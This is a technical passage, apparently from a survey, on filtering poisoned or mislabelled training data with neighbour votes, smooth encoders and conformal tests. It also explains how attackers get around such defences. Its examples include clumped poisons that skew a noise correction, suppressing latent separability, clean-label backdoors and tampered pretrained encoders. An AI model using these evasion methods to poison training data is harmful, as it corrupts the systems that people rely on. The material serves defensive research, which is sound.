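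|η(u) − η(v)| ≤ H × (distance from u to v)^α.

With α = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition. A smaller α lets η change more over short distances. For example, with α = ½ and H = 1, η can change by 0.1 between points 0.01 apart, ten times what a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows.

The spacing of the corrupted examples enters through their minimum pairwise distance S₂(C), the distance between the two closest of them. Theorem 1 takes a margin Δ and an acceptable failure probability δ, and requires that

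K_l × log²(1/δ) × log n / Δ² ≤ k ≤ K_u × min{S₂(C)^D, Δ^(D/α)} × n,

where K_l and K_u depend only on the clean distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the vote agrees with an example's label exactly when that label is Bayes-optimal. This holds at every point with a margin of at least Δ simultaneously.

Wherever the margin is large enough, the filter catches every example with the less probable label, and the only clean examples it wrongly flags are those with that label. An attacker gains nothing by studying the clean labels before the attack.

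The lower limit on k is needed because the result of a vote among k random labels typically differs from its expected value by about 1/√k. This difference has to be smaller than Δ, so k must exceed some multiple of 1/Δ². The factor log n is needed for this to hold at every position at once.

The upper limit keeps neighbourhoods small. The proof builds on work by Jiang, who showed that the k nearest clean examples all lie within a distance

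r = (2k / (ω p₀ v_D n))^(1/D),

where v_D is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in D dimensions. η can change by at most H × r^α over that distance, and keeping the change below Δ gives the term Δ^(D/α). The term S₂(C)^D keeps r small compared with the spacing of the corrupted examples.

### One corrupted example per neighbourhood

Two points in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so if r is less than half of S₂(C), no neighbourhood can contain more than one corrupted example, and one vote in a hundred rarely changes the result. But one of the two terms that set the upper limit on k is proportional to S₂(C) to the power D. Where that term is the smaller one and D = 10, halving S₂(C) lowers the upper limit by a factor of 1,024. If the upper limit falls below the lower one, the theorem allows no value of k.

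If n clean examples are spread evenly through a D-dimensional ball of radius 1 and the defender uses k = 100, the hundredth neighbour of a point near the centre is about (100/n)^(1/D) away. The corrupted examples there must then be at least twice that far apart.

| Intrinsic dimension D | Spacing needed with 50,000 examples | Spacing needed with 50 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.003 |
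| 5 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1.47 | 1.04 |

Any two points in this ball are at most 2 apart. In ten dimensions, with as many examples as CIFAR-10 has, any two corrupted examples would have to be more than 1 apart.

The spacing also limits how many corrupted examples there can be. If every neighbourhood has a radius below half of S₂(C), the neighbourhoods around different corrupted examples can't overlap, and each contains k examples. So there is at most about one corrupted example for every k examples in the dataset. With 50,000 examples and k = 500, the limit is about 100 corrupted examples, or 0.2%.

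A limit on m, the number of poisons among an example's neighbours, is much more forgiving. The earlier derivation tolerated up to 28 poisons among 100 neighbours at Δ = 0.4. S₂(C) depends only on the closest pair, so a single close pair among 500 well-spaced poisons can rule out every k, even though two votes would change almost nothing. (Read literally, the definition compares only distinct points and so ignores exact duplicates. The theorem can't hold for a stack of k identical poisons, so duplicates have to count as a distance of zero.)

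Feature-collision attacks break the spacing condition because attackers aim all the poisons at the same target. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover these attacks, but Peri and colleagues' vote still caught nearly all the poisons because its k was so large. Bahri and colleagues leave open whether another measure would better describe how hard a set of corrupted examples is to filter.

They did check the effect of spacing in a simulation. Clean examples came from two round clouds in the plane, centred at (0, −2) and (0, 2). Another 100 examples, all with the wrong label, lay on a square grid around the origin, so S₂(C) was the width of a grid cell. With 100 clean examples and k = 10, accuracy fell as the grid tightened, and reaching 90% took more clean examples. This agrees with the theorem, but it doesn't show that the distance between the closest pair caused the drop, because tightening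 the grid also puts more corrupted examples in each neighbourhood. A theory based on m would predict the same curve.

### How fast the guarantee improves

Theorem 1 fixes the margin in advance, whereas Theorem 2 lets it shrink as clean data accumulate. The upper limit on k becomes K_u × S₂(C)^D × n, and the lower limit grows as n^(α/(α+D)). Within that range, the vote is right wherever the margin is at least

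Δ = K × (√((log n + log(1/δ))/k) + (k/n)^(α/D)),

where K is another constant. The square root covers chance and falls as k grows. The other term covers distance and rises with k. The two balance when k grows as n^(2α/(2α+D)), which leaves a margin of about n^(−α/(2α+D)), ignoring logarithms. For a Lipschitz η with D = 10, this is n^(−1/12), so halving the margin takes about 4,000 times as many clean examples.

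Theorem 3 adds Tsybakov's noise condition, which limits how much of the clean data is ambiguous. For some constants B and β, and for every Δ,

Pr(a clean example's margin is below Δ) ≤ B × Δ^β.

If the data lie evenly along a line and η rises steadily from 0 to 1, the share of examples with a margin below Δ is 2Δ, so β = 1. A larger β means that fewer examples lie close to an even split. Under this condition, the vote's error rate on new examples exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most about n^(−α(β+1)/(2α+D)). With α = β = 1 and D = 10, halving this bound takes 64 times as many examples.

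These rates match the best achievable on data with no corrupted labels, up to logarithmic factors. The match is less impressive because the spacing condition allows so few corrupted examples.

For clean data, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta had already obtained such rates under a similar margin condition. They also showed that if no point has a margin below some Δ*, the share of points where the vote is wrong falls exponentially as n grows, though the fall can be slow at first. In a ten-dimensional Lipschitz case with Δ* = 0.4 and a smoothness constant of 1, it takes about 2.6 billion examples by their formula to bring that share below 1%. *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin* (2026) continues this work with a different margin condition.

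### The filter on real datasets

Bahri and colleagues tested the whole method on images and on small tables of data. They looked for neighbours among the network's logits, the raw scores (one per class) it uses to pick a label. They kept 5%, 10% or 20% of each dataset as trusted data and corrupted the labels of the rest at eleven noise rates from 0 to 1. "Uniform" noise replaced a label with one chosen at random from all the classes, and "flip" noise with one chosen from the other classes. "Hard flip" noise used a fixed list of confusions, so that, for example, every affected cat was labelled a dog.

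The table shows the area under the curve of test error against noise rate, for uniform noise and 5% trusted data. Lower values are better. Gold Loss Correction is a rival method that uses the trusted data to estimate how often examples of each class are mislabelled as each of the others.

| Dataset | No filter | Neighbour filter | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
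| Fashion MNIST | 2.54 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.95 | 1.62 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.74 | 5.03 | 5.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.29 | 9.57 | 9.59 |

The filter helped on every image dataset except CIFAR-100. In separate experiments without trusted data, it also did much worse than the best method on CIFAR-100. Bahri and colleagues suspect that the vote is less reliable in the 100-dimensional space of logits. Elsewhere the results hardly depended on k, and the researchers suggest that a fixed value such as 500 should work for large datasets.

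Hard flip noise matters more for poisoning, because an attacker's labels are also systematic. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the filter was competitive under the other two kinds of noise but fell behind under hard flips. Bahri and colleagues point out that structured errors are harder to outvote because the wrong votes all go to the same label.

That may not be the whole explanation. In their scheme, only half of the selected labels change, so at a noise rate of 0.8, 60% of cats keep their label and 40% become dogs. Among 500 neighbours that really are cats, "cat" should still be the most common label almost every time. The network's latent space may be the weak point, as it was in Dey and Islam's experiment with flipped labels. Gold Loss Correction also has an advantage here, because it estimates a table of label confusions.

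Kong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels*, used the neighbours' vote to correct labels instead of deleting examples. They found that using the whole training set as the reference set works badly when much of it is mislabelled, so they counted votes only from the examples that the network had learned most easily. Networks are usually slow to learn accidental labelling errors, but they may learn an attacker's poisoned examples easily.

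### Wrong labels at random

The filter worked at noise rates far above 0.2%, so the spacing theorem can't be what explains its success. Older results on random errors come closer. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, assume a Lipschitz η and flip each label at random. If a 0 becomes a 1 with probability τ₀ and a 1 becomes a 0 with probability τ₁, the probability of seeing label 1 at a point u is

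(1 − τ₀ − τ₁) × η(u) + τ₀.

When the two flip rates are equal and below one half, this probability is on the same side of one half as η, so the more probable label stays the same and only the margin shrinks. If 40% of labels flip at a point where η = 1, the margin falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The vote then needs roughly 25 times as many neighbours, since k scales as 1/Δ². The neighbours needn't be any closer, because the Lipschitz constant shrinks in the same proportion as the margin.

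Gao and colleagues proved that in this case the vote's error rate approaches the lowest possible if k grows with n while k/n falls to zero. A single neighbour isn't enough, because with noiseless classes and 20% of labels flipped, copying the nearest label gives an error rate of 20% however much data there is. Their bound for finite samples is very loose. With L = 1, D = 10, k = 100 and n = 50,000, one of its terms is about 9, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

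If the two labels flip at different rates, the neighbours' vote can stay wrong however much data there is. Reeve and Kabán (2019) give an example in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*. The data are spread evenly along a line, and 10% of 0s and 30% of 1s flip. Across the middle third of the line, the correct label is 1 with probability η ≈ 0.58, but only 45% of the observed labels are 1s. The vote therefore chooses 0, and more data make this outcome more likely. Including neighbouring stretches where the same thing happens, this keeps the error rate about 7.4 percentage points above the lowest possible.

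Gao and colleagues proposed fixing this by moving the threshold. In this example, choosing label 1 whenever it gets at least 40% of the votes gives the right answer everywhere. The defender can estimate the flip rates from the lowest and highest local shares of 1s in the dataset, which should be about 10% and 70% if η reaches 0 and 1 somewhere. Reeve and Kabán proved that this corrected vote matches the best rates for clean data, up to logarithmic factors, under Tsybakov's condition and Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's version of smoothness.

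However, an attacker can exploit this correction because it relies on extreme local shares, which poisons can create. A tight clump of k poisons labelled 1 would produce a local share of 100%. The defender would then conclude that 1s never flip and raise the threshold from 40% to 55%, which is worse than making no correction. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) accordingly treats poisoning attacks and noise processes as different problems.

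### More dimensions, fewer assumptions

*Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data* (Shubham, Karjol and colleagues, 2026) addresses the spacing theorem and studies cutstats, a form of the vote that gives nearer neighbours more weight. It proves that the permitted range of k eventually disappears as the dimension rises, if everything else stays fixed. The paper gives K_u = ω × v_D × p₀, and the volume v_D falls from 2.6 at D = 10 to 0.026 at D = 20 and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ at D = 100.

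Holding p₀ fixed exaggerates the collapse. If the data fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, p₀ equals 1/v_D, so p₀ and v_D cancel. But the factor S₂(C)^D remains, and it still closes the range if the closest corrupted examples are less than 1 apart.

Their solution is to remove dimensions that don't affect the label. If rotating an input never changes its label, the defender can replace each vector with its length, and D becomes 1. They tested this on artificial data with 45% of labels flipped, keeping the 40% of examples that agreed best with their neighbours. In 200 dimensions, about 74% of the kept labels were correct whether they used lengths or the original vectors. In 1,000 dimensions, 75% were correct with lengths but 55% with the original vectors, no better than keeping examples at random.

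Nobody knows the exact symmetries of photographs, so a network has to learn them. On CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with real annotators' mistakes, a representation learned without labels raised the share of correct labels among the kept examples from 77% to 90%. On rotated digits with 40% noise, the same kind of representation lowered that share from 99.7% to 78%, so a learned space can be worse for the vote than the original pixels.

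Requiring a density of at least p₀ everywhere rules out data with long, thin tails. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) loosens this condition and finds the best possible rates without confining the data to a bounded region. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) includes a large-sample result for labels chosen by a majority vote of neighbours. *A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise* proves separate guarantees for purity (the kept data are clean) and abundance (enough of the clean data survive), which roughly correspond to limits on misses and false alarms, respectively.

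### From mislabelled data to poisoned data

The spacing theorem doesn't require a model of how an attacker chooses labels, and this remains true for poisoning. The theorem covers only two classes, but that isn't a serious restriction because the earlier argument for several labels also applies here.

The density condition is more of a problem because K_u depends on the sparsest part of the clean data, so one rare kind of picture can lower the permitted k for the whole dataset. The theorem also covers only the region of latent space where clean data occur, because η is undefined elsewhere. Catching poisons outside that region would again require a separate distance test.

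In this theorem, a label is wrong if it isn't Bayes-optimal, regardless of what a human would say. The theorem therefore covers the doctored dog image that lies among the fish. But when its conditions hold, it also guarantees that the neighbours' vote will keep a clean-label backdoor poison that still lies among its own class.

The largest gap between the theorem and the method is that the theorem takes φ as given, while the method has to train a network to produce it. When trusted data are available, Bahri and colleagues train two preliminary networks, one on trusted data alone and one on everything, and use whichever is more accurate on held-out trusted examples. This is sensible for careless mistakes, which lower accuracy. But a backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary examples almost unchanged, so the network trained on everything would often be chosen because it has seen more data, and the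 attacker's poisons would then influence φ.

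## Do learned representations meet the assumptions?

The theorems about neighbour votes take φ as given. They apply to a real network only if labels change slowly across its latent space, the data vary in few enough directions, and the attacker did not influence φ. Researchers have measured something close to each of these conditions, though usually for other purposes.

### Do neighbours share labels?

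A network's vectors can contain information about a label without placing examples with that label near each other. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) gives an example from networks that predict the forces between atoms. A classifier trained on their vectors to identify a material's crystal system, a broad class of symmetry, scored 0.82 out of 1. Agreement among nearest neighbours peaked at about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that every neighbour has the same label. The two scores are not directly comparable, but a difference makes sense because a trained classifier can ignore irrelevant coordinates, whereas a neighbour search uses them all. A network's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a nearest-neighbour vote will work in its latent space.

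In *CANDOR*, Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026) measured neighbour agreement for 22 encoders (networks that turn images into vectors) on 605,443 images, mostly chest X-rays. For each image showing a given condition, they found the five most similar images with the condition and the five most similar without it. They called the image discordant if the five without the condition were more similar on average. They searched equal numbers of images with and without the condition, so vectors unrelated to the condition would make half of the images discordant.

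| Task | Specialist encoders | General-purpose encoders | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue | 3–6% | 7–9% | 12% |
| Bird species | – | 5–6% | 44% |
| Aircraft variants | – | 4–13% | 44% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 10–19% | 16–20% | 24% |
| Malignant skin lesions | 19–20% | 20–25% | 37% |
| Chest conditions | 28–38% | 41–43% | 46% |
| Glaucoma | 43–48% | 49–55% | 46% |
| Mammograms | – | 46–58% | 54% |

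A discordant clean image would probably lose a label vote. Even with the best encoders for tumour tissue, 2.7% of images were discordant, several times the 0.6% of clean images that Peri and colleagues removed in their first experiment. Glaucoma images showed the same pattern as crystals. About half were discordant, yet simple classifiers trained on the same vectors detected the disease better than chance. Larger networks didn't help much on chest X-rays, where one family of encoders had nearly the same discordance rate across a 40-fold range of sizes.

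The five nearest neighbours of one X-ray of a collapsed lung all came from patients without the condition. The nearest X-rays without the condition were about 1.0 away and the nearest with it about 1.2 away, where the maximum possible distance between two vectors is 2. If all these labels are correct and noiseless, η changes from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1.0, so the Lipschitz constant L must be at least 1. The guarantee then covers only neighbours within 1.0, and most neighbours that would vote correctly are farther away.

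Real training sets seldom have equal numbers of each class. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used every available image as a candidate, between 73% and 93% of the chest images with a condition were discordant, depending on the encoder, and the share was higher for rarer conditions. Much of this is due to chance, because a larger group contains more close matches. With shuffled labels, the median was 99.6%. But the imbalance also affects a vote among neighbours. If a condition is rare enough, η stays below ½ everywhere, so "absent" is the Bayes-optimal label even for X-rays that show the condition, and the vote would flag nearly every correct diagnosis.

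The distances between classes can also be small compared with the spread within them. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average distance of 26.3 within classes and 10.9 between them for one encoder. The second figure is presumably the distance between class centres. If the classes are equally spread out, two pictures from different classes are typically √(26.3² + 10.9²), or about 28.5, apart, which is only 8% more than two pictures from the same class. A nearest-neighbour vote can still work with a difference this small, but the classes don't look widely separated.

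In an earlier study, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found clear gaps in pixel space between images with different labels. They measured the distance from every training image in four datasets to the closest image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance was 0.737 for MNIST, 0.212 for CIFAR-10, 0.094 for SVHN and 0.180 for a subset of ImageNet.

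The last two figures leave out a few bad examples. SVHN contained the same picture twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and the ImageNet subset had three pictures labelled both cat and dog. Three bad examples among SVHN's 73,257 mean that no Lipschitz constant can hold for noiseless labels.

A gap above zero doesn't show much by itself, because any finite dataset without such duplicates has one, even if its labels are random, though Yang and colleagues found larger gaps with the real labels. For the vote to have a guarantee, an example's neighbours must also be closer than the gap. On CIFAR-10, two different photographs of frogs would have to match to within 0.212 at every pixel, which must be rare. The classes are separate in pixel space, but the examples are too far apart for that separation to guarantee the vote.

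### How many directions do the data vary in?

Estimates of intrinsic dimension usually come from distances between neighbours, because in high dimensions a small increase in distance takes in many more of them. If an example's neighbours lie at distances T₁, T₂, ..., T_k, one common estimate is

D ≈ 1 / (average of log(T_k / T_i) over the nearer neighbours i).

In two dimensions, the hundredth neighbour is about 41% farther away than the fiftieth. In twenty, it is only 3.5% farther.

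In 2019, Alessio Ansuini and colleagues applied such estimates to each layer of image networks and found that the estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in six language models. The estimates peaked between 19 and 22 in all six, although the models' vectors had from 768 to 2,048 coordinates.

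Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these figures don't measure the true dimension. Nearly every standard network layer is a Lipschitz function, which can flatten a surface into a line but can't turn a line into a surface. The true dimension therefore can't rise from one layer to the next, but the estimates rose in all three language models they tested, and for single classes of pictures in an image network. The estimates rose because the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought the ratios of those distances closer to 1. On artificial data of known dimension, the estimates were too low, by a margin that grew rapidly with the true dimension.

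For language models, they point out that the true dimension is zero. Text is built from a finite set of tokens, so the possible inputs form a list of separate points, and so do their vectors. This is correct but of little help to a defender, because a set of isolated points behaves as if it had zero dimensions only at very small distances, where an example's nearest neighbours are exact copies of it.

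The estimates may be more useful for neighbour tests than this criticism suggests. A guarantee depends on how quickly neighbours get closer as the dataset grows, and the ratios of neighbour distances measure this directly at the distances where data exist. An estimate of 20 dimensions means halving the distance to the k-th neighbour would take about a million times as many examples, if the same pattern continued at shorter distances. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.4, as in the earlier calculation, 20 dimensions would require 2 × 10¹⁶ examples. Schulte and Rügamer also cite evidence that estimates differ between classes of pictures, so one class may need far more data than another.

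No dataset will meet a requirement of that size, so a practical guarantee would need classes far enough apart that an example's existing neighbours are already closer than the gap between classes, without shrinking the neighbourhood. A defender can check this without estimating any dimension, by comparing each trusted example's k-th neighbour distance with its distance to the nearest example of another class.

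### Can a small change cross the gap?

How well a Lipschitz φ protects against feature collision depends on the distance between the classes' vectors. Suppose φ has constant K and puts every clean dog at least s away from every clean fish. If an attacker changes a clean dog picture by less than s/K, its vector moves by less than s, so it can't land on a clean fish. If the change is less than s/(2K), the vector also stays closer to the original dog than to any clean fish. With s = 10 and K = 5, these limits are 2 and 1.

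A smooth φ prevents these poisons rather than detecting them. The altered dog's vector stays among those of other dogs, so the picture passes the vote, but it is too far from the fish's vector for the collision to work. The argument does not cover false labels, because an attacker who can relabel a picture doesn't need to move its vector. It also does not rule out clean-label backdoors or gradient matching, since neither requires a poison's vector to be close to its target's.

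Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove the corresponding result for inputs to a trained classifier. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L and the classifier's answer stays the same within a distance ε in latent space, then it stays the same within ε/L in input space. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses the same step, but its Lipschitz constant only has to hold near the given input.

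A small K is not useful by itself. Dividing every vector by ten divides both K and s by ten and leaves s/K unchanged.

Khan and colleagues tried to train smoother encoders by adding random noise to each training picture and penalising the network if the noise moved the vector more than 0.032 times as far as it moved the picture. With an ordinary last layer, accuracy rose from 98.2% to 98.4% on MNIST but fell from 79.0% to 76.3% on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, it fell from 73.2% to 65.2%, partly because the penalised network learned more slowly and every network had the same training time.

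The benefits also varied. On MNIST, a smooth encoder combined with a classifier that compares inputs with typical examples kept 53% accuracy under an attack that reduced the accuracy of every ordinary network to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed to alter the same kind of classifier's output was 0.194, whether or not the encoder had been trained to be smooth.

Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they measured how sharply a classifier's scores could change near each test image. On CIFAR-10, the smoothest training method reduced the average local Lipschitz constant from 426 to 13, but accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.5%. On the ImageNet subset, the constant fell from about 32,000 to 201, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.9%. But a larger network on MNIST became much smoother without losing accuracy.

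Yang and colleagues argue that the loss comes from current training methods, not from the data. Because the classes are separate in pixel space, a classifier that measures the distance to each class can be smooth and perfectly accurate. Ordinary network designs can come close to this classifier. When they trained networks on the test pictures, accuracy was nearly 100% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, even under attack. The unsolved problem is how to find such a network without the test pictures.

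### Keeping unlike pictures apart

Even with an upper limit on how much it stretches distances, φ can send very different pictures to nearly the same point, a problem known as feature collapse. Training a network only to tell dogs from fish does little to preserve any other difference. A strange picture could therefore land in the middle of the dogs, where a distance test would miss it.

A bi-Lipschitz φ has a lower limit as well as an upper one. For some a above zero,

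a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖.

Suppose pictures of a dog and a fish are 20 apart in pixel space, and the attacker can change the dog picture by at most 2. The altered picture is still at least 18 from the fish, so with a = 0.5 their latent vectors are at least 9 apart. The attacker can't make the vectors match without also making the pictures alike in pixels.

The pixel gaps that Yang and colleagues measured indicate how strict these limits would have to be. If every two CIFAR-10 pictures with different labels are at least 0.212 apart, their vectors are at least 0.212a apart, and s/K is at least 0.212a/K. Protecting against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, a standard size in attack experiments, would require K to be less than about 6.8a, so φ would have to preserve pixel distances to within a factor of about seven.

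Enforcing a high lower limit would undermine the reason for using a latent space. Two frogs photographed against different backgrounds are far apart in pixels, and a vote works better if φ brings them together, which a high lower limit prevents. Schulte and Rügamer also note that a bi-Lipschitz function leaves the dimension of the data unchanged, so φ would keep all the dimensions that make neighbours so distant in pixel space. The accuracy losses above came from penalising large moves alone. A lower limit would probably add to them, because it prevents the network from discarding variation unrelated to the label.

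### Where should the encoder be trained?

A defender can train φ on the suspect data or use a frozen encoder, which was trained elsewhere and has fixed weights. Training on the suspect data adapts φ to the task. In a small experiment by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, encoders trained on chest X-rays had an average discordance of 33% when they learned from the labels and 38% when they learned from the images alone. But an attacker may have falsified the suspect data's labels, and if φ learns from them, the neighbours' votes are no longer independent.

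Some defences rely on the attacker's influence over φ. Activation clustering, for example, looks for poisons that form a separate cluster within a class after the network has trained on them. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found that such separation is common but that attackers can suppress it. Separation in one layer can also disappear in later ones, as it did in the attack that Le and colleagues plotted.

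With a frozen encoder, the suspect data can't affect φ. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* reports that making 40% of labels wrong changed the average distance within classes by only 2.4%. That change came from counting pictures in the wrong class, since their vectors did not change.

Before using their encoder on other datasets, Han and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100 to predict each picture's label from the labels of similar pictures, much as a neighbour test does. They chose this method because ordinary classifier training makes classes easy for a last layer to separate but doesn't necessarily put similar examples together, the same weakness that appeared with crystals and glaucoma.

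A frozen encoder may fit the new task poorly, as the higher discordance of general-purpose encoders on chest X-rays suggests. Some detectors can also miss poisons when the encoder is frozen. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) kept a pretrained encoder largely fixed and trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 data in which 20% of the target class was poisoned. Activation clustering caught 72% of the poisons when the trigger was a small patch, but none when it was a faint overlaid picture. After filtering and retraining, the patch attack still succeeded 76% of the time and the overlay attack 82%.

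The same blending might help a label vote. If an encoder ignores the trigger, a truck falsely labelled "deer" still lies among trucks, and their labels outvote its own. The vote would still miss a clean-label poison, because its label matches what the image shows.

The frozen encoder could also be poisoned. Zhang and colleagues describe dishonest providers, outsiders who upload altered copies of public encoders, and attackers who poison the pretraining data. *BackdoorIDS* warns that training on internet data gives attackers more opportunities. Freezing an encoder stops poisoned examples in the new dataset from changing it, but this doesn't help if the same attacker has already tampered with the encoder.

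For a system that identifies radio transmitters from their signals, *SEI-SHIELD* (2026) computes neighbours with an encoder trained without labels, so wrong labels can't move examples closer to the wrong neighbours. This is a good defence against labelling mistakes, but if the defender trains such an encoder on the suspect data, an attacker who alters the inputs can still influence φ.

### Averages and worst cases

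Most of these measurements are averages over clean examples, but a guarantee needs a constant that holds wherever an attacker chooses to act. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, noise moved the vectors of MNIST pictures by an average of 0.028 times the size of the noise. This was below the target of 0.032, but a quarter of the sampled pairs exceeded the target. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.081, and 95% of pairs exceeded the target. Khan and colleagues stress that the average is only a lower bound on the true constant, and they do not claim to have certified it.

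Random noise is especially bad at finding the worst case when there are many pixels. Suppose a function of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and leaves the others unchanged. Noise spread evenly over all directions would typically be stretched by a factor of about 2. An attacker with access to the network could search for the direction stretched by 100.

Yang and colleagues searched for the worst direction around each picture, but averaged the results over pictures. If 999 pictures had a local constant of 1 and one had a constant of 1,000, the average would be about 2, and an attacker could start from the exceptional picture. Their search could also miss a worse direction. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, as Khan and colleagues note. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a guaranteed upper limit, but for twenty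 layers with a constant of 2 each, that limit is over a million, which would make the protected distance s/K too small to matter.

The label probability η is even harder to check, because the defender sees labels rather than probabilities, and only where there are clean examples. A discordance rate of 3% doesn't show whether the exceptions are scattered or concentrated in one region where an attacker could hide poisons. Clean data can rule out a proposed constant, as SVHN's duplicate picture does for noiseless labels, but can't confirm one, because η might change sharply where the sample has no examples.

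## What can be proved with clean data and no smoothness assumption?

Clean data can support a guarantee that doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, though they can't confirm such a constant. A defender with some trusted examples can rank a suspect example among them by how odd it looks, and a clean example has only a small chance of being one of the oddest. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction, and Esfandiari and colleagues build their main theorem on it.

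### Ranking ten examples

Conformal prediction starts with a non-conformity score, a number that is higher the worse an example fits with the others. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (2021) gives one based on neighbours:

score = (distance to the nearest example with the same label) / (distance to the nearest example with another label).

Suppose a defender scores nine trusted pictures this way, looking for neighbours in a separate clean collection, and gets 0.25, 0.38, 0.41, 0.56, 0.72, 0.85, 0.94, 1.1 and 1.6. A tenth picture arrives without a label. The nearest frog is 10 away, the nearest dog 13 and the nearest airplane 20. The defender tries each label in turn and computes a p-value,

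p = (1 + number of trusted scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of trusted scores, here nine.

| Label tried | Score | Trusted scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 10/13 = 0.77 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dog | 13/10 = 1.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Airplane | 20/10 = 2.0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The prediction set at level ε contains every label whose p-value is above ε. At ε = 0.1 it contains "frog" and "dog", and at ε = 0.2 only "frog".

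If the ten pictures are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their probability, the new picture's score under its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. Its p-value is 0.1 only if that score is the highest of all, which happens at most one time in ten. The prediction set at ε = 0.1 therefore contains the true label at least 90% of the time. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) uses the same counting argument to show that coverage is at least 1 − ε for any n and ε. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable.

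The argument uses only ranks, so it works with any score, as Shafer and Vovk (2007) point out in *A tutorial on conformal prediction*. Even with random scores, the prediction sets would contain the true label 90% of the time, though they would also contain about 90% of the wrong labels. But the score must treat the new example like the old ones. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) warn in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a model trained on the trusted examples but not on the new one will tend to give the trusted ones lower scores. The defender can avoid this by training on separate data, or by retraining with the new example included, once for each candidate label.

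Training examples already have labels, so a poison detector needs only one p-value per example. If the tenth picture had arrived with the label "airplane", a defender using ε = 0.1 would flag it. The defender would also flag at most 10% of clean examples on average, regardless of η, the density of the data or φ. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) also shows that if scores never tie, the false alarm rate is at least ε − 1/(n + 1). With a large reference set, the defender therefore loses about a fraction ε of the clean data even without an attack.

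That rate is an average over possible reference sets, and a defender has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, note that p-values for different suspect examples depend on one another because they share a reference set. With 99 trusted examples and ε = 5%, the actual false alarm rate typically differs from 5% by about two percentage points. With 999, it typically differs by about 0.7 points.

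### Comparing a clean dataset with a suspect one

The Conformal Separability Test of Esfandiari and colleagues takes a dataset known to be clean, a suspect dataset and an input. For each possible label, it computes a p-value from each dataset and keeps the smaller of the two. It raises an alarm if the largest of these smaller p-values is at most ε, which means that no label belongs to both datasets' prediction sets.

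Suppose a backdoor makes a network answer "deer" when a truck carries a trigger. The p-values for such a truck might look like this.

| Label | From the clean dataset | From the suspect dataset | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Deer | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Frog | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The largest number in the last column is 0.03, so the test raises an alarm at ε = 0.05. For an ordinary truck, both datasets would give "truck" a high p-value and there would be no alarm. Many anomaly detectors built on conformal prediction work only when a prediction set contains a single label. Comparing whole sets also works when they contain several labels, as they often do with neural networks.

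The theorem applies to attacks that are effective in a particular sense. Suppose the trigger turns a picture with label y into a picture x′ that the attacker wants the network to label y′. Write p_C for p-values from the clean dataset and p_S for those from the suspect one. The attack is effective at level r on that picture if

p_C(x′, y′) < min(r, p_C(x′, y)), and

p_S(x′, z) ≤ r < p_S(x′, y′) for every label z other than y′.

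Under this definition, the clean data make the attacker's label implausible, and the suspect data make it the only plausible label. The truck meets the definition when 0.03 ≤ r < 0.8.

By Theorem 3.39, if the clean dataset is exchangeable and the other is effectively poisoned, the two are "conformally separable", meaning that the probability of an example's label being in both prediction sets is below (1 − ε)², or 81% at ε = 0.1. Esfandiari and colleagues argue that this probability would be at least 81% for two independent, exchangeable datasets, so an effective attack produces a disagreement that clean data should rarely produce.

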